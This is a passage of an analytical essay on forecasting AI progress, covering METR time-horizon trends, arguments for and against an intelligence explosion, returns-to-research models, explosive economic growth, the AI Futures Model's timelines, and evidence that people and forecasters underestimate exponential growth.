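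The bias can also go the other way, if people learn what agents are good at and stop giving them anything else. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents to monitor runs, a task with a 79% success rate in the November figures. If a tenth of all tasks switched from serving code to monitoring and neither success rate changed, the average would rise by about five points. More than two-fifths of the tasks would have to switch to produce the whole 23-point rise since March, so changes in the mix of tasks could explain part of the rise but probably not all.

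The usual remedy is an experiment that randomly selects which tasks people may do with AI. METR started one with programmers in August 2025, after the study that had found a slowdown. METR said in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. The people who benefit most from the tools are presumably the least willing to give them up, so the experiment would have understated the benefit.

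Outsiders can sometimes measure real work without relying on a company's account of itself. Epoch AI (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 included more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Some of the changes may have taken several days to prepare, and the times are an AI's guesses. But both figures came from the same method, and a fourfold increase within a year is hard to explain without some real gain from AI.

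None of these records is long enough to show the shape of the growth curve. OpenAI's 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, and an exponential curve and a straight line can both pass through those two points.

| Date | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2026 | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| January 2027 | 3.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| October 2027 | 11.7 hours | 4.6 hours |

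More measurements from the summer of 2026 would hardly help, because the two curves differ by at most about 12% between March and October, and a rough estimate of how long tasks take people can easily be off by more than that. By October 2027, the exponential would be 2.5 times as high as the straight line. OpenAI's records could show that difference if its researchers were still giving agents similar work.

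## Whether AI that improves AI can outrun diminishing returns

Forecasters can reason about what would drive AI progress instead of waiting for more data on it. If AI does the research that improves AI, each advance speeds up the next. But each advance also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### Good, Chalmers and proportional improvement

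Good argued in 1965 that a machine which surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument shows that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but not how much better its designs would be or how long they would take. Outperforming any one person is also easier than outperforming the thousands of people at the company that built the machine, although that company could probably run many copies of it.

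In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would lead to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument assumed a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence would have risen more than a hundredfold.

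This growth is exponential if every generation takes the same time, and hyperbolic if smarter machines also work faster. But the thesis has to hold at every step. If each improvement is half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence levels off 21% above where it started.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) finds that Chalmers supports the thesis with a single example. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries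 were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than showing that it is false.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His first reason is that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

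A forecast like Bostrom's needs very strong evidence, but superintelligence may not require the kind of growth he forecasts. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a superintelligence might count as twice or a thousand times as intelligent as the best humans. METR's time horizons have already grown several thousandfold without an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. This is probably his best argument, but it does not by itself settle whether AI can outrun diminishing returns, because a growing number of researchers can find more ideas each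 year even as each one finds fewer.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad says one bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, since AI research that went ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year. If half of the process couldn't speed up, the whole could become at most twice as fast, so the argument depends on the size of the bottleneck.

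His fourth reason, physical limits, applies mainly to chips. Ordinary silicon may have about twenty years of efficiency gains left, but better software can run on existing chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that human-level intelligence is possible with only the energy and data a person uses. AI systems today need far more of both, and there is no particular reason to think the brain is the best possible design.

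Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He relies partly on Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear gains. He also notes that the largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

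AI can keep improving itself even if intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. If a developer makes an AI that does research run twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. The amount of research can rise even if no copy is cleverer. It won't quite double, because copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, but cleverer copies could make up the difference.

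### Moore's law and falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how fast research productivity is falling. They defined it as the growth rate that research produces, divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. In the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

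Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling at the pace of Moore's law grew eighteenfold. Thorstad takes this fall in research productivity as evidence that self-improving AI would slow down in the same way.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done their own design work, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research effort, effort would have grown far faster than ideas became harder to find.

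This also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes self-improvement with the formula

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom assumes that optimisation power, the quality-adjusted design effort going into a system, rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. To get hyperbolic growth, he also assumes that recalcitrance, the effort required for one more unit of intelligence, falls as 1/I. He justifies the assumption about recalcitrance by supposing that the capacity of AI systems has doubled every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that effort actually rose eighteenfold.

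Correcting that mistake makes little difference. By the end of the period, engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors per year as at the start, with 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If the transistor count stands for intelligence (I), recalcitrance fell as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1). Growth in Bostrom's model is then proportional to I^1.8 instead of I², which is still hyperbolic.

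Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other objection, that a transistor count is not a measure of intelligence. If ability rises with the logarithm of the count, as chess ratings do with computing power, the same history is one of steady gains that required ever more effort, and Bostrom's loop would slow down. The record of Moore's law isn't enough to determine whether it would, because chips have never done their own research.

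### When self-improvement speeds up

Economists who model self-improvement usually replace intelligence with software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing. Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far, with both set to 1 at the start. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E, so

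S = E^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the software efficiency then means twice as much research per month, so effort accumulates at a speed proportional to S:

dE/dt = cS = cE^r

where c is a constant. Growth is therefore exponential if r is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Two effects determine how long each doubling takes. For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. This factor is 0.89 when r is 1.2 and 1.19 when r is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

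| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.8 months |
| Fourth | 10.1 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth | 28.5 months | 6.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten | 12.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |

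With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after four years and seven months, but growth would not feel like an explosion at first, because the first four doublings take 20 months, compared with 24 for an ordinary exponential. With r at 0.8, growth slows but never reaches a plateau, because S eventually rises as the fourth power of time. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway but still allow large and lasting progress.

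In reality r won't stay constant, because software efficiency must have some upper limit. As developers approach that limit, r will fall below 1 and then towards zero. Growth that began as hyperbolic would then level off, forming an S-shaped curve. Whether AI reaches superintelligence before that happens depends on how much improvement is possible before r falls, which nobody has measured.

Progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, software at first improves ten times as fast, whatever the value of r. If r is low and effort doesn't increase further, the extra speed fades as the easier ideas run out. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic therefore shows that AI is contributing a lot of research effort, but not that r is above 1.

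### Estimates of r and the supply of experiments

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide uncertainty. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

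This range allows almost any outcome. If the first doubling takes six months and r stays constant, ten doublings take 15 months at the top of the range and about 9,000 years at the bottom. Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which start when AI can do all AI research, gave a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

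Estimates of r are so uncertain partly because research effort has two main inputs, researchers and computing power for experiments, and both have been growing. If software efficiency has tripled each year while the number of researchers has grown 1.5-fold and the computing power for experiments fourfold, the estimate of r depends on how much each input matters.

| Weight on researchers | Implied r | r × weight | Growth if AI does the research on a fixed supply of computing |
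|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 2.7 | Speeds up |
| Two-thirds | 1.5 | 1.0 | Exponential |
| Half | 1.2 | 0.6 | Slows down |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | AI researchers add nothing |

The third column matters because AI can supply more researchers but not more chips. If researchers have a weight of one half, doubling their number raises research effort by only 41%, or half a doubling. Growth speeds up only if r multiplied by the weight exceeds 1, so in this case r must exceed 2. The same three growth rates are therefore consistent with either an intelligence explosion or a slowdown, depending on the weight, which nobody knows well.

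More efficient software may ease a shortage of computing for experiments by reducing how much each experiment needs. If that need fell in proportion to the gain in efficiency, r alone would again determine the outcome. AI researchers could also choose better experiments, or run small ones and predict the results at large scale. But some methods prove useful only in very large models, and developers use efficiency gains to train better models as well as to reduce the computing that training requires. Experiments at the frontier may therefore need as much computing as before.

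The supply of computing is also growing. In the half-and-half case, if computing for experiments continued to grow fourfold a year, having AI do all the researchers' work would eventually roughly double the pace of software progress. The pace would then hold steady, so there would be no explosion. If growth in computing later fell to 1.5-fold a year, as it might once spending reaches its limit, software progress would settle at about 60% of its original pace, even with AI still doing all the researchers' work.

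Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled to estimate how much AI has sped up the company's researchers. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software supplied half of past progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, though Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Cotra gives researchers and experiments equal weight in software progress, so the speed-up of researchers must be the square of that factor, or four to nine. Because faster progress has also used up easy ideas faster, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day outside.

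Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the initial speed-up Cotra's result requires, but such self-reports are unreliable. That result is also sensitive to the weights. With a weight of two-thirds on researchers, the required initial speed-up is only about three to five times.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The assumption of equal weights makes this less likely. Under that assumption, a twofold gain in overall progress requires a large gain for researchers, so even a large further gain for researchers would produce only a modest gain in progress. With a fixed supply of computing, the loop would keep accelerating only if r exceeded 2, or if better AI raised research output by more than its gain in efficiency. AI could also speed up progress by taking over more of the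 tasks that people still do, until none were left.

### Explosive growth in the wider economy

A fixed supply of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months. Over several years, AI could also help build chip factories and power stations, and earn the money for them. Erdil and Besiroglu study this larger loop, asking whether AI that can replace human workers would produce explosive growth. They define explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, a rate that doubles the economy in less than three years.

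In their main model, output is

Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology, β measures how output responds to extra inputs, and K is the stock of everything people can buy more of, including machines and AI workers. Doubling K multiplies output directly by 2^β. It also doubles research effort, which improves technology. From the work of Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the returns to research for the US economy at 0.32, so a doubling of effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32. Altogether output grows by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32).

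If β + 0.32 is above 1, as it is for any β above 0.68, doubling the inputs more than doubles output. The economy can then produce the inputs for the next doubling sooner, so growth is hyperbolic. If land and other fixed inputs reduced β to 0.9, the sum would still be 1.22.

This is the best reply to Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns. An r of 0.32 is far too low for research alone to sustain runaway growth, but the model still produces hyperbolic growth because the economy also accumulates workers and machines. The reply is limited because the model describes output, while Thorstad is discussing intelligence. He treats claims about economic growth as a weaker and more serious proposal. He also argues only that diminishing returns mean advocates of an intelligence explosion need strong evidence, not that they make one impossible.

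Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require technology to improve. They take a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost about $15,000 a year. If AI could do a worker's job for that price, the world would have to invest only about a fifth of its output for growth to exceed 30% a year. If the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, the price is $150,000 and the world would have to invest everything it produces. But if chips became cheaper and the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, it would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years.

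They also calculate what happens if AI can't do a tenth of all tasks. Under strict bottlenecks like Thorstad's, output could rise at most tenfold as people move to the remaining tasks. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, to a degree within the range economists have estimated for machines and labour, output could rise a hundredfold. This assumes practically unlimited AI work on the other nine-tenths. The increase would be explosive only if it came within a few decades.

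In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that anything like this had begun. He argues that a singularity depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If replacement is easy, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, and the whole economy starts to grow at the pace of computing. Otherwise, the share falls and slow-growing inputs limit overall growth. Nordhaus tested for rising shares of information and capital, faster productivity growth and other signs. Most tests were negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that the transition would come around 2100 or later.

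These tests cover the period before AI could do much office work or programming, when computers were replacing only routine calculation. They are good evidence that cheaper computing alone does not cause explosive economic growth, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace researchers. An intelligence explosion inside a few companies also might not show up in national accounts until well after it had started.

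The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth almost automatically, by assuming that output can buy ever more workers who produce ever more output. It argues that the figure of 0.32 would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, unless there were a major breakthrough. Rising returns in one business may also not produce rising returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can become steadily more productive, but people eventually get tired of pizza, and better ways to make pizza may not help with hamburgers. The essay predicts that AI will speed up growth for a time through a series of S-shaped curves.

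The essay also calls the model fragile, because growth in the simplest version explodes if β is slightly above 1 and settles down if it is slightly below. This is less of a problem for Erdil and Besiroglu's result, which holds for any β above 0.68. But that margin comes entirely from the 0.32, which was estimated from an economy in which people did the research. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that they are extrapolating far beyond the data, and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

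Superintelligence doesn't require explosive economic growth, and the essay concedes that the argument might work for scientific research even if it fails for economic output. Economic growth matters mainly because it pays for computing. Even if output grew 30% a year and chip performance per dollar grew 49%, a constant share of output would buy only 1.9 times as much computing each year, while training compute has recently grown fivefold a year.

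### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, has built the most detailed public model that turns these quantities into dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, each of which ends with a milestone:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
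- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI that also matches the best human at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Human researchers are then obsolete.
- **Superintelligence:** an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model originally dated the first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. It simulates the later stages thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others the intelligence explosion dies out first, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

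The fastest runs usually depend on research taste improving enough, by itself, to make each doubling of ability come sooner than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the condition that r exceeds 1. Better coding matters less and less in these runs because the supply of computing power for experiments limits progress. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

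The median forecast for full automation of coding in the AI Futures Project's model moved from 2027 or 2028 in the April 2025 version to 2032 in the December 2025 version. The delay came mostly from changes to how the model handles AI's contribution to research, and less from new evidence. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his own median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

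*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup factor minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup factor of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI made coding only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. As long as growth stays exponential, a 25-fold error in the present gain moves the forecast by only two years.

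The AI Futures Project also changed the model in August to include the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Delays like this don't appear in the simple equation for r, where every improvement takes effect at once.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

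Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The simplest method extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line and gives a date between July and September 2027. An estimate based on growth in the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date was later.

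The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company, and several start from the same METR report. Filtering is especially risky because it assumes that the observation is right, but when a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either one may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with 80% of the gain due to AI, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

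The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it does not require AI's contribution to grow further. It would fail if the recent pace did not last or if research taste improved more slowly than the capability index suggests. But it does not depend on r, which matters much more for what happens after AI has replaced human researchers. The forecasters were much less certain about that period. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

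If r is too low for software to improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed supply of chips, the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher matters more. If it arrived in 2027, computing would keep growing fast for about three years, until spending reached its likely limit around 2030, but if it arrived in 2032, that growth would already be much slower.

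## Sudden change and overwhelmed observers: experiments and the record of forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic surprised even the forecasters with the most detailed public model of AI progress. Vinge expected surprises of this kind. He wrote in 1993 that as the Singularity drew nearer, the idea of it would become commonplace, but that its arrival "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown", perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. After that, he predicted, developments people had thought a million years away would probably come within a century. Kurzweil's 2005 book similarly describes a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects only people who merge with their machines to keep up.

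The claim that unaided people will be unable to foresee or follow the change could mean three things:

- **Surprise:** AI reaches some level of ability long before forecasters expect it.
- **Loss of expertise:** people who study AI full-time can no longer tell what the newest systems can do.
- **Upheaval:** AI transforms society before people and institutions can adapt.

The claim that change will surprise forecasters needs different evidence from the claim that society will fail to adapt to it. A test score that no forecaster expected can leave everyone's job unchanged, and a society can fail to adapt even when forecasters predicted the change correctly.

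### How much warning each curve gives

Observers of exponential growth get the same warning at every stage. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by the same percentage every year and always takes 33 years to grow tenfold. Under hyperbolic growth, each tenfold increase takes less time than the last, so observers get less and less warning. The hyperbola in this table starts at 1 and first doubles after ten years.

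| Growth | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 33 years | 18 years |
| From 10 to 100 | 33 years | 1.8 years |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 33 years | 9 weeks |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 33 years | 7 days |

Someone who expects each doubling to take as long as the last will be right if growth is exponential, but if growth is hyperbolic, each doubling will arrive in half the time they expect.

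Exponential growth can still be too fast for people to follow, but because its doubling time is constant, it would have been too fast from the start. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law about AI. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew about 11-fold in two years. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about 100-fold. The government's difficulty depends on the doubling time, and keeps getting worse only if the doubling time keeps falling. The doubling time of METR's horizons has fallen, but METR has published too few growth rates, on changing sets of tasks, to show that the curve is a hyperbola.

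Steady growth could also produce a sudden change in what people can use AI for. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but managers routinely divide year-long projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If most long projects divide this way, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any length, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and for those the limit on length would disappear almost at once.

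### Experiments on exponential growth

An exponential gives constant warning, but this is useful only to people who can work out what the growth rate implies. Wagenaar and Sagaria found in 1975 that most people can't do this by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a formula. If each number in a series is e^b times the one before, people continue the series as if the factor were roughly e^(βb). The correct β is 1, but β was typically below 0.2.

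For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step, so after five more steps it reaches about 22,000. Someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 at each step and answer about 400.

Hamann's *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. But later experiments found the same bias. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students 20 seconds to extrapolate each of several series. Some students saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw five or seven numbers covering the same range. Those who saw three gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven did. All the groups took little account of the growth rate, but widely spaced numbers made the students more willing to guess high. For the same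 reason, someone who follows every minor AI release might notice the growth less than someone who checks once a year.

The students were told to assume that the process continued "uninhibited", so their low answers were mistakes and not plateau arguments. Without that instruction, a low answer could also have reflected a reasonable belief that growth would level off.

The Covid pandemic let researchers ask people about exponential growth they were living through. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 Swiss university students on 25 and 26 March 2020, when schools and most shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases and had to answer without a calculator. The researchers varied how they described the growth and what they asked.

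| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Time to 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Time to 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

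Giving a doubling time improved estimates, and asking for a date instead of a quantity improved them more. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Students were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the disease. Cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 986,000 cases in 30 days, but the students' median estimate was 8,600.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the same month. Participants guessed the case numbers for the previous five days. On average, their guesses formed almost a straight line, too high at the start and too low at the end, and underestimated the growth by 46%. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the error. In the last study, participants forecast cases 15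 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those of the other participants.

Wagenaar's earlier work had found no benefit from extrapolating step by step. Lammers and colleagues probably found one because their steps matched the doubling time they had given participants, who therefore only had to double a number five times.

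Changing how growth is presented also reduces errors. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people made much more accurate estimates from charts with a logarithmic scale. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much smaller errors when a series decreased, though even then only about a quarter of people extrapolated correctly.

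AI forecasters already use the most effective of these remedies. They quote doubling times, draw logarithmic charts, ask when AI will reach a milestone, and use calculators. If the bias in these experiments were the only source of error, AI forecasts should have been about right.

### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasts of AI progress in recent years have been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model by June 2022 to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%.

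*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers improved over a two-year forecasting contest, but superforecasters kept underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same pattern in a 2022 tournament, where experts underestimated AI progress and superforecasters underestimated it more.

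Forecasts from a later Forecasting Research Institute survey went out of date even faster. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected models to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Those are seven famous questions worth $1 million each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve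 one by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for these low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's numbers often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Students in the experiments made a similar mistake.

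Errors are smaller when forecasters extrapolate a doubling time, as Cotra did in January 2026. The 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, METR's November estimate of about 40 hours would grow to about 50 by the end of December. The January forecast was therefore about half the likely figure, and the March forecast was at least double the likely figure. At that growth rate, a factor of two is an error of less than four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and the result.

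Forecasters in other fields have also predicted plateaus too early. Astral Codex Ten cites the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra's comparison of actual solar installations with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency expected 244 by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The projection implied growth of 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%. The same error recurred for years, and the agency's statement that its projections are scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, does not explain why.

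The United Nations' projections also repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too early. The decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it continues in Chile and Colombia. The UN's demographers were right that the decline must end, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, but they couldn't use that limit to predict when. These examples and the failed logistic forecast for METR's horizons come from a list of plateau forecasts that went wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

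### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasts of superhuman machines have long been too early. Good's forecast that one would be built within the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge's thirty-year forecast of March 1993 ran out in 2023, but his wider range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2001 essay, he predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2023, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, bought about 1/350 of that computing power at the price of Nvidia's H100. Gaming chips offered more computing power per dollar but still fell short by a factor of about 100. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, the H100's shortfall would take about 15 years to close.

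Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, still looks plausible, and Lifland and colleagues think it may come sooner. Companies bought tens of thousands of expensive chips rather than waiting for a $1,000 computer to match a brain. If the 2029 forecast proves right, it will be partly because this spending made up for hardware that improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent failures. By August 2026, the anonymous site had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. In Todd's broader comparison, AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Developments they expected within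 six months usually took six to 18 months.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many forecasts specific enough to score. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. The outcomes in the first three rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the outcome in the last row comes from Todd.

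| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

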